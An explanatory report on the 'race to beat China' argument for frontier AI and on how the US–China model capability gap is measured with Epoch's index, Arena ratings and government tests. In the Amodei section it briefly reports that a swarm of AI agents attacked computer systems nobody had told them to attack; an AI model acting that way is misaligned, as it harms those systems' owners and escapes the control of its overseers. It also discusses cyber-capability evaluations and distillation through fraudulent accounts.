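# The "Race to Beat China" Argument for Frontier AI, and How the US–China Gap Has Changed

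## What the argument claims and who makes it

The "race to beat China" argument holds that the United States must develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) quickly, because otherwise China will take the lead and authoritarian government will gain. American officials, executives and investors have made versions of this case since about 2017. In September 2026, President Donald Trump put it as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this line among its examples of the race narrative.

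The contest is over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training such a model takes a lot of computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips, and serving it to customers takes more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, ranks compute as the most important ingredient. American companies develop the best chips, so since October 2022 Washington has relied on export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking machines and related technology to China.

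Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese developers have often chosen open release, which helps a model spread but also lets users remove its safeguards. A rival who cannot download a model can still learn from it by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs.

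Only the United States and China compete at this level. An analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) puts them alone in the top tier because they combine strength in technology, infrastructure, research and commercial use, and it ranks a group of "middle powers" below them. In early 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion initiative for large AI computing centres, and President Emmanuel Macron announced about €110 billion in investment pledges for France. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, judged that European investments on this scale still looked small beside private plans in the United States. Anthropic says Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but are short of chips and capital.

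### The five premises

Advocates seldom set the whole argument out. Written as a chain, it runs like this:

1. A lead in AI brings great economic and military power.
2. China is trying to take that lead.
3. Faster American development keeps the lead or widens it.
4. A lead leaves its holder room to make AI safe.
5. American leadership is better for liberal democracy than Chinese leadership.

Any of the five premises could be false even if the other four are true. The United States might have the best model but get little power from it if factories, energy and alliances matter more. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model is supposed to become military domination. China might want AI mainly for economic growth, in which case American companies are racing one another. American advances might reach Chinese developers so quickly that speeding up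 American development also speeds up China's. A company with a year's lead might use it to go even faster. On the fifth premise, Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* pointed out in 2025 that many Americans see their government as increasingly authoritarian, which makes American AI harder to present as the free alternative.

Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together about one chance in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This figure is rough, because the premises are not independent and some policies need only three or four of them. An advocate can also answer that a one-in-three chance of Chinese AI dominance is enough to act on. That answer works if racing carries little risk. Rendall and colleagues argue that it carries a lot, because the United States could lose the race it started, the race could set off a war, or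 both countries could lose control of the systems they build.

### Three versions of the policy

People who accept most of the chain still disagree about what to do, and the disagreement is sharpest over chips.

The most familiar policy is to accelerate and deregulate. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the slogan in the AI policy publication Transformer, includes the quotation. As the White House's lead adviser on AI, David Sacks defended Trump's repeal of President Joe Biden's AI order, arguing that Biden had burdened American companies without asking whether China would do the same. House Speaker Mike Johnson also favors this policy.

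The position became federal policy on 23 July 2025 with the publication of "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan". Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan, which opens by claiming that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". It calls for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up permits for AI infrastructure, buying more AI for government (especially the Pentagon) and discouraging state AI laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critical study of this programme, quotes the plainest version of the reasoning, which is that the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation".

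This policy relies mainly on speed, so it depends on the third premise and barely uses the fourth. It also has its own definition of winning. Several of its supporters doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Sacks instead defines winning by adoption, saying the United States will have won when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, selling chips to China can count as progress. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Beijing to have a reason to build its own.

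Anthropic gives the opposite advice about chips. Its paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published on 14 May 2026, recommends a policy of denying and leading. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove that limit on repression. It also worries that whichever government controls a new model could put its abilities to military use within weeks. Finally, it argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressed to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them.

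Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close despite having so few chips by using two workarounds. The first is to obtain restricted American chips, either by smuggling them in or by renting them in data centres abroad. Renting is legal because US law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. The second is to distil American models on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic believes that if Washington closed both routes, democracies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities.

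The paper divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption (how well a country builds AI into its firms and public services), global distribution (whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on), and resilience (how well a country stays politically stable while its economy changes). It mostly leaves resilience aside. Anthropic concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster. Anthropic also dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line.

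Its two scenarios are set in 2028, by which time the company expects AI that can transform whole economies. In the first, Washington has tightened the controls and stopped most distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Allies adopt American technology, democracies set the rules, and Beijing has reason to negotiate over safety. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Beijing has put them to use faster in its economy and armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI across much of the world.

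The second scenario looks much like the present. Anthropic estimates that American models were "at least several months ahead" in May 2026, which is close to the gap the paper treats as a failure in 2028. So the paper proposes widening the gap a great deal rather than just maintaining it. The scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. Anthropic gives no probabilities for them and does not describe a third case, in which Washington tightens every control and Chinese developers catch up anyway.

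Four months later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different use for the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported the appeal on 12 September. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside every frontier company; common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies; and agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

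Amodei does not propose to give up the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Denying China this technology then takes the role that speed has in the third premise, and the fourth premise becomes the plan's main purpose. Supporters of acceleration were not persuaded; Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

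### How the argument spread

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer reports that in the same year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official eventually decided the story was a sales pitch. In April 2018 a news photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes at a congressional hearing. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he was prepared to answer that it "strengthens Chinese companies".

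By 2019 the idea had reached a presidential primary debate, where Pete Buttigieg warned that China could soon "run circles around us" in AI. The Intercept collected such remarks that summer, including a call by the defence contractor Palmer Luckey for a national AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race. It complained that nobody could say what the United States was meant to beat China at.

The US government took up the argument seriously in 2021. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a national commission on AI chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned that without action the country would probably lose its AI leadership to China within a decade. When the commission closed that October, its leaders continued their work through a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The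 export controls followed a year later. The thinking behind them came partly from outside industry, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of compute as a chokepoint to people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some officials came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

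*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how leading developers also changed their language, moving within about two years from promising benefits for all humanity to warning of a contest between nations.

Two events in January 2025 then brought the argument to a much wider public. On January 20, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, which advocates of deregulation took as proof that the race was close. The next day Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The Action Plan came out six months later. The debate revived in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

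### Industry's part in it, and what that proves

*US-China AI Race* (AI Now Institute, 2023) documents how companies and their allies have cited China when lobbying against antitrust bills and privacy law, and for public funding of AI. In 2021, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper that called a set of antitrust bills a threat to national security. Former defence and intelligence officials followed with a similar letter, and *Politico* later found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or were linked to. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill to require safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for training on copyrighted work. According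 to the AI Now Institute, companies at first invoked China mainly to resist regulation, and later also to seek subsidies, investment and infrastructure.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 into recurring themes. In one theme, industry witnesses tied light regulation and an American lead to national values, and senators repeated the link. Chris Coons of Delaware, for example, asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies against a Chinese system. The study is good evidence that industry witnesses and senators used the same language, but weaker evidence that the witnesses influenced the senators, because senators had their own reasons to worry about China and the method cannot show who persuaded whom.

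Some of the specific claims were also weak. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, cautioned that China's technology companies "are not going to be broken up". Within a few years Beijing had tightened antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent. It had also passed data protection rules while American lobbyists were saying that China had none. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one critique that calls the race narrative a fiction in important respects, and notes that many of its promoters stand to gain from it through investments and looser rules.

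A company that profits from fear of China may still be right about China, and some people who make the argument have no product to sell. Transformer acknowledges that some are true believers with legitimate concerns. Werner, who attacks the rhetoric, shares its underlying belief that AI is too powerful a technology to let rivals have the advantage. The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the think-tank work behind Biden's chip policy.

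The reply is logically correct, since who asserts the five premises doesn't make any of them false. But the lobbying record does make the companies' word weaker evidence, especially because companies with opposite interests use the same slogan to support opposite policies. Nvidia, which loses sales under the export controls, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers those controls hold back, says America wins by withholding it.

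## How a gap between two countries' models is measured

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, estimates of how far it trailed the best American models ranged from a few weeks to half a year. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that it had caught up with models that led the field "just weeks ago". The article also cited an April estimate from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that put DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, about eight months behind. These estimates are for different models, so both could be right, but estimates for a single model can differ just as much. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro lagged by about eight months on CAISI's own tests, compared with about two months on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to publish.

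### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two meanings of "gap". The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

If both sides improve steadily, the backward-looking gap is the difference in points divided by the leader's yearly gain, and the forward-looking gap is the same difference divided by the follower's yearly gain. For example, if the follower is 7 points behind, and the leader gains 14 points a year while the follower gains 10, the backward-looking gap is six months and the forward-looking gap is a little over eight months.

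Most published figures are backward-looking because they need only past data, while a forward-looking gap is a forecast. For example, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026, with a 90 per cent band of roughly 9 to 14 months.

A gap in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. The research group Epoch AI publishes a single scale of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. A 7-point gap therefore equals six months at the newer pace and 14 months at the older one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point when he wrote that "the months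 are denser now". His *On Kimi K3* put the model at least four months behind and probably six.

Companies release models weeks or months apart, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the Chinese model's score. In Epoch's figures of 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 scores 157.3 points. The American record-holders on either side of it are OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February with 156.2 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March with 158.6. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex gives a gap of 5.3 months, which is too long because Kimi K3 scores higher, while counting from GPT-5.4 Pro gives 4.4 months, which is too short. A straight line fitted through the successive American record-holders passes 157.3 around 10 February, which makes the gap about 5.1 months.

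scaling01 prefers the fitted line because it leans neither way and shows whether the gap is growing. Its weakness is that it smooths over sudden jumps, so it would be unfair to Kimi K3 if the model really were a break with the past.

For its long-run comparison of the two countries, Epoch AI instead calculates, for each day, how long ago the leading American model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap therefore grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases something better, so a figure quoted on the launch day of a strong Chinese model is a low point.

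### Item response theory

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark cannot track progress for long, because strong models soon all score close to 100 per cent. Also, no one runs every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings.

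Schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams, and they solve it with item response theory. Its core is one formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is the slope. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is one half. P approaches 1 as ability rises further above difficulty and 0 as it falls further below.

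A benchmark's slope sets how sharply a model's expected score rises with its ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the expected score rises from 25 to 72 per cent as ability goes from 140 to 150. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it rises only from 39 to 59 per cent. ARC-AGI separates models well if their abilities are near its difficulty but is useless for models far above or below it, while WeirdML separates models more weakly over a wider range.

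Nobody can observe ability, difficulty or slope directly, so a computer estimates them. It starts from guesses, compares the scores they imply with the real scores, and adjusts all the guesses together until the fit is as good as possible. This method can compare two models that have no test in common, provided that other models' scores link their tests.

The result has no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a percentage gap such as "Kimi K3 is 3 per cent behind" is meaningless, but a gap in points can be interpreted. When Epoch launched the index,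 it found that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Kimi K3 is about 5 points below Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring American model when Kimi K3 appeared.

The ECI also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. They kept the assumption because it was simple and still predicted most scores fairly well.

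CAISI uses a simpler version of the formula that gives every task the same slope. It fits the formula to individual tasks, whereas Epoch fits it to whole benchmarks. In its May evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted a trend line for each country through the models that had beaten all earlier models from that country.

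CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 200-point lead therefore multiplies the odds by √10, or about 3.2. If the leading model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1. A model 200 points behind has odds of 1/3.2, or about 0.32, so its chance of success is 0.32/1.32, or about 24 per cent.

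The same 200-point gap makes much less difference to success rates on an easy task. If the leader succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the follower succeeds about 97 per cent. Two models can therefore seem equal on old benchmarks and far apart on new ones. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Their scores on three mathematics competitions were within 3 percentage points of each other, but on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent and DeepSeek's model scored 46 per cent.

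### Rankings built on votes

Arena, a public website, rates models without an answer key. People compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The mathematics is closely related to item response theory, but uses the opposing model's rating in place of the task's difficulty.

These ratings are the source of a widely repeated figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the American leader ahead by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The report lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview at 1,464, a difference of 39 points. Stanford appears to have divided this difference by the Chinese model's rating, which gives 2.7 per cent. Dividing by the American model's rating gives 2.6 per cent. The report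 does not calculate these percentages consistently, since it gives a 49-point gap between closed and open-weight models as 3.3 per cent in one place and 3.4 per cent in another.

Dividing the gap by any rating gives a meaningless percentage, because Arena's scale, like the ECI, has no natural zero. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions about votes would stay the same, but Stanford's gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent.

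The standard chess rating formula converts a lead of d points into the favourite's chance of winning, 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). With a 39-point lead, voters would prefer the American model to the Chinese one about 56 per cent of the time.

That is a small lead, so Stanford's conclusion holds for what voters prefer. It doesn't show that the models are equally able, because voters may not be able to tell which of two answers to a very hard question is correct. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, was the highest-scoring Chinese model on Epoch's index as of mid-March 2026. It scored 10 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, a gap equal to nearly nine months of progress at the frontier's pace. Stanford's chapter also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that developers can raise their Arena standing by privately testing variants and by training on Arena-style data.

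### Kimi K3 under each method

Kimi K3 looks strongest when measured by votes. It took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it scored 1,679 against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By the chess formula, voters would prefer it to Fable 5 about 57 per cent of the time. In Arena's general text ranking, it also passed Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had launched only seven weeks earlier, so "weeks" fairly describes that result.

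The testing company Artificial Analysis combines benchmark scores into an index from 0 to 100, using its own weights. Kimi K3 came third on the index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the nearest American models, with a central estimate of about 1.5. The fitted trends gave a gap of 2.9 months. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of it.

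The blogger scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's ECI score from Epoch's first test results and Moonshot's own figures, because Epoch had not yet scored the model. The estimate was 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That estimate put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Epoch later scored the model at 157.3, which was higher but still between the same two American models.

| Measure | Gap from the nearest American models | Gap from fitted trend |
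|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | Ahead of all rivals | Not calculated |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary ECI estimate by scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |
| Epoch AI's later ECI score | 4.4–5.3 months | 5.1 months |

The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the spacing of two American releases and is not a margin of error. Uncertainty in the score produces a much wider range. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. On Epoch's trend line, those two scores correspond to gaps of about seven months and three months, without counting any error in the line.

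Much of the disagreement between the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI comes from difficult reasoning. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, where some American models solve close to 90 per cent. The ECI includes that result, but Arena's ranking of web pages cannot reflect it. The Arena result may be more relevant to a firm that builds websites. The race argument concerns general capability and its military and scientific uses, so the ECI is the better guide to it, and about five months is the best single figure for the gap at Kimi K3's release.

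### What can distort the result

Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, scaling01 counted 24 that tested vision or agent tasks and none that tested long documents, cyber skills or advanced mathematics.

Developers can also train towards public tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case its index understates their lag. Evaluators can guard against this by using private tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used one called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 42 per cent, against 78 for GPT-5.5. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public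 coding test, the scores were 75 and 81. The wider gap on PortBench suggests that GLM-5.2 was trained towards the public test, but doesn't prove it, because the same pattern would appear if PortBench were simply harder.

Outsiders can't check whether secret tests are fair, and CAISI is part of a government that wants its own companies to lead. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3: the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert argues that many of the people shaping the discussion have clear incentives to play down the best open models, and a reader could suspect CAISI of the same. A technical objection is that CAISI gives every task the same slope, although Epoch's slope estimates for ARC-AGI and WeirdML differ by a factor of more than two.

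CAISI answers some of this. It says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to rule out faults in its setup. It defends the single slope as simple and good at predicting scores.

Epoch's index is a better check because a separate organisation runs it with a different formula. On Epoch's trend line, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about nine months behind at its release, slightly more than CAISI's estimate of eight. GLM-5.2 was between eight and nine months behind, whereas CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, then only six months old. The two organisations share some public benchmarks, so they could share some errors. Still, CAISI's gaps are smaller than Epoch's for these two models, and they should be larger if CAISI were tilting its results against Chinese models.

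Scores also depend on how hard the tester works to get the best out of a model. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, the model scored 5 to 10 per cent higher. CAISI caps the amount of text a model may process on some tasks, which favours models that need less text to reach an answer. Kimi K3's published scores come from its maximum effort setting, and Mowshowitz notes that it typically uses far more text than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests.

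For its capability tests, CAISI also had the American models' outer layer of safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is a reasonable way to measure what a country's developers can build, but it overstates what ordinary customers can get from those models, and so overstates the gap they would notice.

None of these measures includes cost. The cost of a task depends on both the price per word and how much text the model uses. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more. A buyer with a fixed budget might therefore get more from the Chinese model even where it is less capable.

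Finally, these measurements date models from their public release. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. In a case like this, dating American models from their first internal use would lengthen the measured gap by about six weeks, unless Chinese developers hold their models back for as long.

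## Whether the capability gap has narrowed or widened since 2023

Chinese developers caught up considerably between 2023 and January 2025. Since then, their lag behind the American frontier has varied from about two to nine months, depending on the date and the measure, and only some measures show it shrinking. The capability gap itself has not shrunk and has probably grown, because American models now improve much faster, so each month of lag is a larger difference in capability.

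### From 2023 to the end of 2025

Every model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over this period, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. These data end in December 2025, but an American model still held the record in November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 169 points until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, on 9 November.

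In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, gives them 94.1 and 95.5 on its composite of benchmarks. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May, so the lag was about seven months. But by December, OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models.

DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, followed in January 2025 and cut the lag further. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag with the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over several years. He counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the public release of an open-weight model with the same score. R1 was 130 days behind o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was released on 12 September 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses 17 benchmarks,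 also found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

Epoch's 14-month maximum must therefore date from 2023 or 2024. Chinese models stronger than R1 came out in May and July 2025, before the lag could have grown from about four months to 14.

Both Raschka and the LessWrong analysis compare open models with closed ones, so their earlier figures are weak evidence about China. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from July 2024, was only 71 days behind on Raschka's measure, a smaller lag than that of R1, which came out six months later. The comparison is better evidence about China from mid-2025, because Chinese developers had by then taken the lead in open models. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released in July 2025, scored 145.3, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released two weeks later, scored 139.6.

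The Alibaba model was also 2 points below xAI's Grok 4, and the margins of error overlapped. Then Chinese progress on the index stalled. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2, all released between September and December 2025, scored between 144.6 and 145.3. American scores rose to 150 with GPT-5 in August and 154 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November.

Government tests suggest the same stall. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 from August. CAISI did not estimate the gap in months, but its scores suggest the lag depended heavily on the task. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released more than five months earlier. In one mathematics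 competition, it scored 93 per cent and narrowly beat GPT-5, which was then three months old.

### The record in 2026

In May 2026, CAISI published its first clear estimate of the gap that year, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The model performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. CAISI treated this lag as typical, writing that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored about the same on CAISI's tests as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. On Epoch's index, both Chinese models were eight to nine months behind, but Kimi K3 cut the lag to about five months in July.

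Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released its weights on 4 November. Raschka rates the model level with Claude Fable 5.1, which puts it 64 days behind the closed frontier counting from the release of its weights, or 52 days counting from when access went on sale. No better open-weight model appeared over the next month, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China was about three months ahead of the United States in open models.

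| Date | Chinese model | American comparison | Measure | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best on each day | Best on each day | ECI | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Benchmark composite | About 7 months | SemiAnalysis |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | o1-preview | Progress Index | 130 days | Raschka |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | SWE-Bench Verified | More than 5 months | CAISI |
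| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | CAISI's tests | About 8 months | CAISI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Frontier trend | ECI | About 9 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | CAISI's tests | About 6 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Frontier trend | ECI | 8–9 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Frontier trend | ECI | About 5 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | First closed model with the same score | Progress Index | 95 days | Raschka |
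| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | Progress Index | 64 days | Raschka |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |

On the Progress Index, the lag narrowed from 130 days to 95 and then to 64 at three successive high points for Chinese developers, but three launches are weak evidence of a trend. On CAISI's tests, the lag held steady at around eight months, with a slight sign of narrowing in June.

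The gap on the ECI widened in spring 2026, then narrowed in July to less than the earlier average. Neither movement is certain, because the scores have wide margins of error. Kimi K3's lag was about two months longer on the ECI than on the Progress Index. If the same difference holds for Kimi K3.1 Pro, that model was about four months behind on the ECI at launch, which would match the shortest lag Epoch has recorded.

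Other results from the same months range more widely. On Artificial Analysis's separate index for new releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on its first day. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53. Fable 5.2 came out 17 days later. At the other end of the range, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a September test that required following the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

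Epoch AI also publishes an average lag for open-weight models as a group. It estimated the lag at three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025, and at four months, or 8 points, in a May 2026 estimate covering the period since January. That is a slight widening, but both estimates predate Kimi K3. Both are much shorter than Epoch's seven-month average for China, although most of the leading open models were Chinese by then. Comparing China's seven months for 2023–2025 with the open-weight models' four months for 2026 would show a dramatic narrowing only because the measures differ.

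### Cyber capability

Skill at breaking into computer systems bears directly on the military side of the race argument, and the American and British governments test AI models for it themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the longest series of results. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

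The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must attack from beginning to end without help. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro also lagged further on the ranges, by more than seven months on the main one compared with five on the short tasks. UK AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what an attacker would need to do.

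Those comparisons used American models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute warned that its figures could not predict how soon open models would match them.

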